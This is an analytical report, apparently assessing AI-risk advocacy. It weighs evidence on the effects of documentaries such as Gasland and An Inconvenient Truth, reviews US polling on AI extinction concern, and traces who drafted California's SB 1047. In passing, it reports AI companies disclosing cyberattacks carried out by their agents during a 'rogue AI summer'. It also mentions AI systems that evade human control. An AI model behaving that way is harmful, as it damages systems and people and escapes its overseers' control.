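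In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) looked for effects of the documentary *Gasland* both nationally and town by town. Nationally, Google searches for "Gasland" outnumbered searches for "fracking" in June and July 2010. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking that June also mentioned the film. Twitter messages about fracking rose by about 6% in the month the film was broadcast and by about 9% in February 2011, around the time of its Oscar nomination.

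The film had less effect on newspaper coverage of fracking. Between May and June 2010, "water" rose from 1.2% to 1.6% of the words in tweets about fracking, but fell from 2% to 1.1% in newspaper articles about it. Vasi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to newspapers' habit of giving critics and supporters equal space.

These national figures have no comparison group, and drilling was expanding fast at the time, so searches for fracking might have risen anyway. The Oscar figures are weaker still because the paper dates the nomination to February 2011 and compares that month with January, but the Academy announced its nominations on 25 January.

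The local evidence is better because towns showed *Gasland* on different days. If the film mobilised people, opposition should have grown in the towns that showed it, soon after each screening. Vasi and colleagues followed all 3,322 cities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia, the states above the gas-bearing Marcellus Shale, for 1,038 days from July 2010. Screening dates came from Fox, protest and meeting dates from an activist website's calendar, and the dates of local bans from a campaign group and town records. The researchers estimated how likely a city was to hold an anti-fracking event on a given day if there had been a recent screening within five miles, adjusting for differences in population, income, unemployment, voting, the number of nonprofits and the number of nearby wells.

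Their estimates imply that an event was about 14 times as likely on the day of a screening as on other days. Some of this may be double counting, because the calendar included any gathering to organise opposition, and a screening followed by a discussion might qualify. The estimates that exclude the day itself are more informative. Events were about 45% more likely in the two months after a screening (margin of error 20% to 77%), but only about 19% more likely over four months, and the effect did not last much longer than that.

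Cities with more anti-fracking events were more likely to pass a ban. In the press release *Study shows how fracking documentary influenced public perception and political change* (2015), Vasi says the film "clearly made an impact, but it was indirect," because screenings led to protests, which led to bans.

The published numbers support this account less well than he suggests. When the researchers left out protests, screenings had a statistically significant link with bans (coefficient 0.634). When they added protests, the coefficient fell to 0.511 and narrowly missed significance, and they concluded that screenings had no direct effect. But if screenings had led to bans only through protests, the coefficient should have dropped to around zero, and it fell by only a fifth. Perhaps screenings also influenced councils in ways the calendar did not record, such as phone calls and private meetings,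 or perhaps the screenings and the bans had a common cause.

### Did activists bring the film, or did the film bring activists?

Local activists are the obvious factor that could have led to both the *Gasland* screenings and the fracking bans. Vasi and colleagues think activists probably helped to organise many of the screenings. Members of the New York and Pittsburgh city councils organised some themselves, and a town whose councillors show the film is probably already moving towards a ban.

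To deal with this, the researchers also compared cities that showed the film with similar cities that did not. They again found more anti-fracking events in the two months after a screening. Matching helps with recorded differences, such as income or the number of nonprofits, but it can't account for unrecorded plans. An organiser who decides in January to seek a ban by summer might show *Gasland* in February and hold a rally in March. The screening would come before the rally and the ban even if it caused neither. The effect's short duration also fits both explanations, because a planned campaign may schedule its events within a few months.

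A lottery could settle whether the screenings themselves made a difference. If 200 towns asked for a screening and organisers of the study drew 100 of them at random to get one immediately, both groups would have equally keen local organisers. Until someone tries this, the fairest reading is that *Gasland* helped people who were already organising, and that the results can't be attributed to the film alone.

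The study is also useful for what it shows about the towns that acted:

- Cities with more nonprofits of any kind held more events and passed more bans. The number of environmental nonprofits made no detectable difference, so the campaign seems to have drawn on general civic life more than on existing green groups.
- A ban was more likely if nearby cities had already passed one, and in richer and more populous places. It was less likely where unemployment was high.
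- People living close to working wells held fewer events. Many had probably leased their land to gas companies, and some had signed agreements not to speak about it.

More than 240 cities in the region eventually banned fracking. The bans in New York State had little immediate effect because a statewide freeze, which overrode local permits, already prevented fracking there.

### *An Inconvenient Truth*: who acted, and for how long

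Researchers have studied *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film of Al Gore's lecture on climate change, more closely than any other issue documentary. It is also the one campaigners most often want to emulate. An English court examined its accuracy in 2007.

*"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports two studies, one of cinema-goers and one of students. In both, watching the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. But the students' willingness just after the film did not necessarily turn into action a month later, which a survey of people leaving the cinema would not have shown.

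Someone who has just watched a documentary about collapsing glaciers can sincerely intend to drive less but still have to drive to work. Psychologists call this the gap between intention and action. It matters for AI because nearly all experiments on messages about AI measure opinions or intentions rather than actions.

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied purchases of carbon offsets instead. People who buy an offset pay for a project, such as a wind farm or a new forest, that is meant to cancel out some of their emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets sold by the nonprofit Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008, with each buyer's postal area. The distributor gave him a list of the 1,389 areas where the film had played.

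He compared areas within 10 miles of a showing with areas farther away, before and after the release. Suppose monthly sales rise from 100 to 180 in the nearby areas and from 50 to 60 in the distant ones. Sales in the distant areas grew by 20% without the film, so sales in the nearby areas would have been expected to reach 120. They reached 180, so the film's estimated effect is a 50% increase. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country equally, such as a heatwave or national news about Gore.

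Jacobsen's actual figure was also about 50%. His main estimates for June and July 2006 ranged from 45% to 63%, depending on the statistical model. The effect shrank with distance from theaters showing the film, up to about 15 miles, as one would expect if people had to drive there. The estimated effect was larger in conservative areas, though that difference could be due to chance. The estimate probably also includes some of the effect of local reviews and advertising, which would have appeared at the same time as the film.

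The increase weakened in August and September and was close to zero by October. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered one year, so anyone the film had turned into a regular buyer should have bought again in the summer of 2007, but there was no sign of a second rise. Carbonfund did not send a reminder when an offset ran out, and one might have brought some buyers back.

The 50 per cent increase was also small in absolute terms, because so few people bought offsets. Jacobsen calculates that the film produced 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth $16,150. If other sellers had the same increase, the national total would be about 7,280. The film took about $20 million in June and July, or roughly three million tickets at the prices of the time. That is about one extra offset for every 400 tickets. A survey of a few hundred viewers would probably have found no effect. Jacobsen's result is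 therefore compatible with Nolan's, and both suggest that most viewers did not act.

The share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, while the film was in cinemas. Jacobsen, who notes this rise, hoped that the offsets were a sign of a wider change in opinion. Nine points is about 20 million adults, nearly seven times the number of tickets sold, so even if every ticket had converted a sceptic, the film could have directly produced less than a sixth of the rise. News coverage of the film might have had a larger effect, or the rise might have been random variation in the poll.

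### Which parts of the film persuaded people

Two experiments used short clips from *An Inconvenient Truth* to study how viewers respond to an alarming message. *An inconvenient truth* (2011), a paper in the journal Semiotica, tested whether such messages make people give up. Its clips made viewers less happy and less calm, but viewers also felt more motivated to act on climate change, more able to do so, and less inclined to think the problem was out of their control. This is encouraging for makers of frightening films, although it doesn't cover whether viewers acted on these feelings.

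The other experiment, from December 2008, tested whether the speaker matters. American students watched one of four versions of the same three-and-a-half-minute argument. It was presented by Gore in a lecture, by an actor playing a Harvard climate scientist in either a lecture or an interview, or by an unseen narrator speaking over the graphics. On a seven-point scale, students who saw Gore rated themselves about 0.8 points more likely to discuss the information with others than those who heard the narrator. Part of the difference seemed to arise because Gore's version made students more anxious, sad or angry. The results for Gore and the scientist did not differ significantly.

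That experiment had no group that watched something else, so it can't show whether the clip persuaded anyone. The researchers also dropped 73 of the 347 students for leaving the video early. If one version bored people more than the others, the students who remained in each group may no longer have been comparable. Still, the experiment gives a little support to the decision by the makers of *The AI Doc* to put a worried father on screen instead of an anonymous voice.

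### Narrative persuasion

Narrative persuasion means changing what people think by telling them a story. According to one theory, people notice when an advertisement or a speech is trying to persuade them and can argue with it in their heads, but they are less guarded when they expect entertainment, as with a courtroom thriller.

Adkins and Castle, in *Moving Pictures*, tested this with complete Hollywood films in early 2011, when Americans were still arguing about the previous year's health-care law. They randomly assigned 268 students to watch one of three films. *The Rainmaker* is about an insurance company that refuses to pay for a dying man's treatment. In *As Good as It Gets*, a waitress struggles to get care for her son, but the film is mostly a romance. *That Thing You Do!*, about a rock band, was the control. The students answered questions two weeks before the film, just after it,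 and two weeks later.

The design avoids several weaknesses of the studies on AI messages. The researchers told the students that the study was about film ratings and hid the four questions on health care among many others, which made a demand effect much less likely. They also had a control group and a follow-up. The table shows how much further viewers of *The Rainmaker* moved than the control group, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

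| Proposal | Just after the film | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| New agency to oversee insurers | +0.43 (p below 0.001) | +0.34 (p below 0.01) |
| Optional government insurance | +0.24 (p below 0.05) | +0.23 (p below 0.10) |
| Medicare for the uninsured | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.30 (p below 0.05) |
| Government-run health care | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.005 (not significant) |

Four-fifths of the effect on support for the proposed agency remained after two weeks. The film had no effect on support for government-run health care, which politicians and journalists had argued over most. Adkins and Castle had predicted this, reasoning that one more message makes little difference to people who have already heard a great deal about an issue, whereas few people had a settled view about an agency to oversee insurers. But the agency was also the proposal closest to the film's plot, so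 the experiment can't separate the effect of unsettled opinion from the effect of the plot. *As Good as It Gets*, which had a milder message, changed opinion only on optional government insurance.

The theory also predicts that Republicans and Democrats would respond alike, since neither would notice the politics. Adkins and Castle found no significant differences between them, but with only about 90 people per film, the experiment could detect only a gap of around two-thirds of a point or more, which is larger than any effect in the table. It also didn't compare a thriller with a documentary on the same subject, so it shows that stories can persuade, but not that they do so because viewers are less wary.

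This makes it risky to apply the result to *The AI Doc*, whose audience knows from the start that it is about a public danger. A thriller about AI would be a closer match. Documentaries use some of the same techniques, such as a main character and a question that keeps people watching, but their viewers have usually chosen to watch something about the subject.

### Sceptical films

A small Austrian study suggests that films denying a problem may influence people more than films warning about it. Jarrett (2013), in *Climate change sceptic films more influential than advocacy films, claims study*, describes two experiments by the psychologist Tobias Greitemeyer at the University of Innsbruck. In the first, 97 students watched the opening 15 minutes of a film warning about climate change, a film disputing that humans cause it, or a neutral film about Laos. Those who watched the sceptical film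 afterwards had more negative attitudes towards the environment than the other two groups, whose attitudes did not differ from each other. A second experiment with 92 students and different films had similar results.

Jarrett objects that Greitemeyer did not measure the students' attitudes beforehand. Random assignment and a neutral film make this less serious because they provide a comparison, though with about 30 people in each group, the groups could have differed by chance. His stronger objection is that a later survey found that students at the university already overwhelmingly believed in human-caused warming. The film warning about climate change therefore repeated what most of them believed, and only the sceptical film could have changed their minds much.

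If that explanation is right, a film changes more minds when it contradicts what its audience already believes. Most people already say they worry about losing control of AI, so a reassuring film might persuade more of a typical audience than another warning would, though a warning might do more among people who are not worried.

### *The Day After* and President Reagan

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, according to EBSCO's reference entry on the film. The drama shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and what happens to the survivors. Overpeck (2012) traces how the film became a national event, with weeks of news coverage and more public involvement in the debate about nuclear weapons.

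Such a large audience makes a film's effect harder to measure, because the few people who missed it are an unusual comparison group and probably heard about it anyway. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent one. Few other studies of films have asked either question, though a film is unlikely to lead to public action if viewers think acting is pointless. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact.

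AI campaigners tell the story of one viewer, President Reagan. He saw the film at Camp David about a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

Reagan's private diary is good evidence, by the standards of process tracing, that the film upset him, since he had no reason to flatter the filmmakers in it. But it doesn't show that the film changed his policy. In the same entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, he concluded that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his position. Other events that autumn could also have changed his mind, including the Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner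 and a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Harris and Raskin's account of the film's effect on Reagan is plausible, but the diary only partly supports it.

### What carries over to AI

*Gasland* showed people a danger to their own tap water, and many of them lived in a town whose council could ban fracking. Existential risk from AI threatens everyone equally, so no town has a special reason to organise, and no council can stop a company in another state from training a more powerful system. National governments could, alone or together, but a few hundred people at a library screening have much less influence over them than over a town council.

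Some present harms of AI are closer to the *Gasland* case because local bodies can act on them. Data centres need land, water and electricity, and in many places a local permit. School boards can decide whether pupils use chatbots in class. A film about either could plausibly do what *Gasland* did, particularly in towns with many clubs, churches and parents' groups. That would be a success for a campaign on present harms, but a data centre that one town rejects may go to another, and the company would still train its model.

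A film can also work without a local council if viewers can easily act on their own. The Conversation gives the example of *Blackfish* (2013), about captive killer whales at the SeaWorld parks. The film contained no specific call to action, but viewers could simply stay away from the parks. SeaWorld reported falling attendance and revenue after the film came out, and ended its killer whale breeding programme in 2016. No comparison shows how much of this the film caused, though the connection is easier to believe than most. People worried about existential risk have no equivalent option. Cancelling a chatbot subscription is easy, but a very large number of people would have to do it to affect the training of the next model.

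The health-care experiment is more encouraging for AI campaigners, because *The Rainmaker* moved opinion most on a proposal that people had rarely heard debated. People have still heard little debate about most specific AI proposals, such as incident reports or outside audits. Both election networks also supported candidates from both parties in 2026, but if AI becomes as partisan as health care, it will probably be harder for films to change minds.

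The effects of *Gasland* and *An Inconvenient Truth* both faded after about four months, so a film's release date may matter more than campaigners assume. *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas more than seven months before the November 2026 elections, so any similar effect would have faded by polling day. It reached Netflix seven weeks before the elections, when a campaign that gave viewers something specific to do might have had a better chance.

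Opponents can also respond to a documentary. The gas industry helped promote *Truthland*, a film that questioned *Gasland*'s accuracy, and another documentary, *FrackNation*, attacked Fox's evidence and credibility. After the city of Denton, Texas, banned fracking, the industry's allies in the state legislature made overturning the ban a priority and passed House Bill 40, which became law in May 2015 (CounterPunch, 2015). The federal preemption that Leading the Future wants would similarly override state laws on AI.

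## Opinion polls: what changed, and whether campaigns changed it

The Existential Risk Observatory also tracks whether Americans think of AI at all when they think about extinction. As in its experiments, it asks them for the three likeliest causes of human extinction over the next 100 years, without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named it each time:

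| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

This series looks the most encouraging for people who campaign on existential risk, but the measure is rough. Answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as naming AI, but "technology" doesn't. The group admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that 34% is not very meaningful by itself, but it has more confidence in the rise.

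### How certain is the latest rise?

The Observatory gives its sample size as 300. If it surveyed 300 people both in December 2025 and in August 2026, the standard error of the 10-point difference is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is about 7 points, so the true rise was probably between 3 and 17 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

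The group's claim that "the curve is steepening" is less certain. From April 2024 to December 2025 the share rose by 9 points, or 0.45 points a month. The latest rise was 1.25 points a month, but given the margin of error it could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1, so the pace may not have changed. The Observatory itself calls the comparison of rates speculative.

The margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they differ from the country as a whole. When the Existential Risk Observatory published an earlier study in 2023, a reader commented that Prolific's users are liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Nationally, Biden won about 52% of the votes cast for the two men. The group replied that its sample was big enough to detect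 large changes. That is a fair answer about chance, but a bigger sample from Prolific would have the same political and educational skew.

Suppose 40% of graduates and 25% of everyone else would name AI. A panel that is 60% graduates would give a figure of 34%, but the true figure for a country that is 35% graduates would be about 30%. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. The Observatory doesn't mention any weighting. The bias affects the trend less than the level if the mix of people on Prolific stayed about the same.

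### Concern in independent polls

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on public opinion about AI is rare because most surveys provide only a snapshot. Three independent pollsters have repeated a question often enough to be useful here.

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Its latest results, in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), come from 3,488 adults and have a margin of error of 1.8 points.

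The polling firm YouGov measures concern about existential risk by asking people how concerned they are that AI will bring the human race to an end. It first asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more results.

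Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) compares answers from April 2025 and March 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a result from September.

The table sets these beside the Observatory's figures and the main events in the campaign over AI risk.

| Survey date | Events since the row above | Observatory: names AI unprompted | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Pew: more concerned than excited | Quinnipiac: more harm than good |
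|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | | | 37% | |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | 7% | | 38% | |
| April 2023 | Pause letter | 12% | 46% | | |
| July–August 2023 | Extinction statement | | | 52% | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | | 43% | | |
| April 2024 | | 15% | | | |
| August 2024 | | | | 51% | |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36% | | |
| March–April 2025 | | | 37% | | 44% |
| June 2025 | | | 43% | 50% | |
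| December 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 24% | | | |
| March 2026 | *The AI Doc* at Sundance | | | | 55% |
| June 2026 | *The AI Doc* in cinemas and on Peacock | | | 52% | |
| August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | 34% | | | |
| September 2026 | *The AI Doc* on Netflix | | | | 53% |

Pew's figure jumped once, by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. Young adults have grown more wary though the overall figure has been stable, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

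YouGov's figure fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the Observatory's was rising slightly. These trends are compatible because the Observatory measures whether AI comes to mind, while YouGov measures whether people worry about it once a pollster has brought it up. Someone can learn that experts fear extinction, remember it when asked for a list, and remain unworried.

No independent poll checks the most recent part of the rise the Observatory recorded. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were very or somewhat concerned when YouGov asked a similar question in 2026. That is close to the 43% of June 2025, but the new question asked about "a technology" instead of AI, so the result can't extend the series. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten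 human survival, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. More people in that poll worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%).

The share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels (Gallup, 2026). Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

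### Support for regulation

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before *The AI Doc* or the summer's incidents. In Quinnipiac polls, 69% said in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said so in March 2026. In September, 86% said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in which majorities of both parties, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, said the government should do more to regulate AI.

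More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. Offered four options in September, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to slow down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people wanted AI to slow down and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Support for a pause may not have grown. In April 2023, YouGov found that 57% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 22% opposed it. In September 2026, 48% said in a poll for the news outlet Politico that development should pause, and 31% said it should continue. The later question set no time limit, which makes it a bigger request, so the lower figure doesn't show that support fell. But the polls also provide no evidence that three years of campaigning won people over to a pause.

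People who see more risk in AI tend to want more regulation. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, perceived risk predicted support both for slowing AI development and for banning some systems, while trust in AI companies predicted less support for both (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't show which attitude came first, or whether raising people's sense of risk would raise their support for laws.

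### Salience

For *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. The category nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", never got more than 1% between March and September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration.

Respondents can name several problems (the answers add up to 133%), so AI didn't have to displace inflation to score higher. Some worries about AI may be counted under other categories, such as unemployment, but that also got only 1%. Still, this is a hard test, since the environment, including climate change, also got 1% after decades of campaigning and *An Inconvenient Truth*.

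Poll results look very different when the question mentions AI. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77% of registered voters said in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. A voter can sincerely want action on AI soon and still talk about prices when unprompted.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of the gap between believing AI is dangerous and treating it as a priority. It reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in the week after Memorial Day. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both.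 So more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction prioritised other issues, and around two-thirds of those who prioritised AI had not called extinction likely. This last group presumably cared more about jobs, children or data centres.

"Don't care" is a harsh description of that quarter, who may see extinction as distant or doubt that voting can prevent it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American voters about 18 risks. The voters considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as loss of privacy, but more damaging if they happened. Someone who thinks that way could reasonably base their vote on the risk they expect to face first.

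### How the question and the sponsor change the answer

In late June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. In a Verasight poll five weeks later, 69% said they were concerned about "AI dominating humans" (*People worry AI could dominate humans*). Opinion can't plausibly have shifted 26 points in that time.

Domination is a milder outcome than extinction, and easier to imagine. The answer options also differed. YouGov offered two degrees of concern and two of unconcern ("not very" and "not at all"). Verasight offered three degrees of concern and only one of unconcern, "not at all", so anyone slightly uneasy had to choose "somewhat concerned", the answer 28% gave. Counting only people who were very or extremely concerned gives 41%, close to YouGov's figure, although that could be a coincidence.

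Changing the wording doesn't always matter. In April 2023 YouGov randomly asked people one of three questions about a six-month pause. The plain version got 57% support, a version quoting the pause letter's warning got 61%, and a version that also quoted the letter's critics got 60%. Yet the version with the warning got 69% in a larger YouGov poll days earlier. That poll first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, which may have made people more anxious, and it sampled a slightly different population.

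The same experiment provides a baseline for the YouGov series. AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. Before seeing any list, 43% said they were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than the 46% who then said they were concerned about extinction by AI. Anyone concerned about extinction by AI should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming a cause must itself make some people say they are concerned.

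A choice of headline can do as much as a choice of question. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) counts everyone who wants "some level" of regulation, while 57% wanted significant regulation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the Politico poll, for which The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the detail. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority exists only if the moderate group counts. (Public First, the London firm that ran the poll, is not the election group Public First Action.)

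On one question, an advocacy group's poll found less support for its cause than an independent poll did. In April 2023, before showing people any articles or videos, the Observatory asked whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4. Only 24% said yes, less than half the share YouGov found that month. The Observatory had offered "maybe" as an answer, and 37% chose it. Campaigners and independent pollsters agree that AI is a low priority for the public. The Seismic Foundation's low ranking for AI in 2025 is consistent with Gallup's.

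Industry groups can commission polls too, and some public views support their side. In the CBS News poll, most people said that America needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A company could pay to ask only about competition and an advocacy nonprofit only about harm, and both could publish truthful headlines. Independent pollsters help by asking about both. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports a survey from late September 2026 in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

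### Which explanations the dates permit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew's survey two weeks later found national concern almost unchanged from the year before, so the release alone had little effect. Concern rose 14 points over the next seven months, as millions of people tried ChatGPT and both open letters appeared. Given the timing of Pew's surveys, any of these could have caused the rise. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, which ChatGPT affected and the letters barely discussed.

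A British polling series comes closer to testing whether the letters changed opinion. In *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), YouGov reports the share of Britons who chose robots or AI from a list as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023, shortly after the extinction statement. No other cause on the list rose between February 2022 and mid-2023, so the increase doesn't reflect a general rise in pessimism. The letters may well have contributed, but ChatGPT was released in the same period. People were also no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetime.

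Americans' concern fell slightly between YouGov's polls of April and November 2023, from 46% to 43%. If the extinction statement had a lasting effect, concern should have risen over that period. But the April poll came about two weeks after the pause letter, so it may have caught a temporary peak caused by the letter. Concern could also have risen briefly in June and fallen back by November.

Search data suggest that the letters made few people curious enough to look further. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. But tools for tracking searches usually score each week against the busiest one, so a later spike can make earlier interest look negligible. People who hear about a letter on the evening news also have little reason to search for it. And the researchers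 were arguing that campaigners should talk about other things, so the finding suited their argument. Even so, searches would probably have risen more if the public had taken the warning seriously.

Opinion has also shifted considerably without any large campaign. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov. No major film or open letter about AI risk appeared in those six months, but people were using AI more and hearing more about how it might affect their work. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Quinnipiac published the second poll three days after *The AI Doc* opened, so the film can't have contributed much to that increase.

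Pew's survey of 22 to 28 June 2026 is the best available test of whether the film's cinema release changed public opinion, because it came three months after the opening and before the attack on Hugging Face. The share of respondents who were concerned was 52%, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance. The film may still have persuaded its viewers, but there were too few of them for a national poll to detect the change.

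The film and the attack both fell within the period when the Observatory's figure rose from 24% to 34%, so the timing fits either explanation. But the film's audience was too small to account for much of the rise directly. Even the lowest plausible rise, 3 points, is nearly 8 million adults, about 60 times the highest estimate of the film's American cinema ticket sales. For the film to explain the rise, millions more people who had not previously thought of AI as a cause of extinction would have had to buy it, rent it or watch it on Peacock. The Netflix release came after the August survey, so it can't have contributed.

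The summer's incidents are a more likely cause of the rise in awareness. The Observatory guesses that awareness rose because of faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", with the media attention that followed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also says that the debate over regulation intensified after AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by their agents. But broader attitudes hardly changed. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm went from 55% in March to 53% in September. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 6 in 10 registered voters already said in January that the use of AI was moving too fast. AP's figure in late September was 64% of adults, on a slightly different question. In Gallup's list of problems, technology went from below 0.5% in July to 1% in August and September, which may just be rounding. The attack seems to have made extinction by AI easier to think of without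 making many more people hostile to AI or moving it up their list of problems.

The high September numbers have other possible causes too. Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, just after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. *The AI Doc* came to Netflix on 15 September.

Campaigners could argue that their years of warnings prepared people to understand the attack, a contribution that polls like these couldn't detect. But people also had other sources to draw on, including fiction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to AP about its poll, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned *The Terminator* when he turned to the possibility of AI killing people.

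## US legislation and lawsuits: tracing what campaigners changed

Influence on laws is easier to trace than influence on opinions. A bill goes through dated drafts, companies and campaigners write to the committees that handle it, and legislators explain their votes in public. Advocacy nonprofits helped write a California law on AI risk, but the influence that can be traced in Congress came mostly from other groups.

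### What the documents can prove

Researchers who use process tracing look for documents that should exist if a campaign changed a law, such as an early draft with the campaigners' wording. They also have to allow for documents that would exist anyway, since campaigners write letters supporting almost every bill they like and claim a victory when one passes.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign got a reporting deadline into a law, and then looks for two documents. The probabilities in the second and third columns are made up.

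| Document | Chance it exists if the claim is true | Chance it exists if the claim is false | Claim's probability if it turns up | Claim's probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public letter of support | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| Campaigners' earlier draft with the same deadline | 40% | 4% | 91% | 38% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. For the draft, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04) is about 91%. Finding a letter of support adds almost nothing to the claim, but not finding one nearly rules it out. Researchers call this a hoop test because a true claim has to pass it. The earlier draft is a "smoking gun" because finding it almost settles the matter. Failing to find a draft proves much less, since campaigners also work by phone.

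### Who wrote SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco, according to Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund before moving to Encode. Calvin told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener first published an "intent bill", which states an aim without the legal detail, and then approached the Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action for help completing it. Calvin said the groups added more technical detail, though Wiener followed the details closely.

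Writers on both sides agree that these groups played a large part in shaping the bill's text. Astral Codex Ten's sympathetic *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. Pirate Wires' hostile *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claims that the Center for AI Safety "drafted the bill in all but name". The groups' exact share is uncertain, because a supporter may exaggerate it to praise them and an opponent may exaggerate it to make Wiener look controlled by them. But the two are unlikely to have invented the same collaboration, and Calvin's account confirms that it happened.

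The blog post also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons", where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future.

Some of the bill's contents are poor evidence of the groups' influence. Calvin said that the three kinds of danger it covers (weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks, and AI systems that cause havoc and evade human control) came from an executive order by President Biden. Its requirement for safety plans turned the companies' existing promises into law. Another author might well have included both without any campaigner's help.

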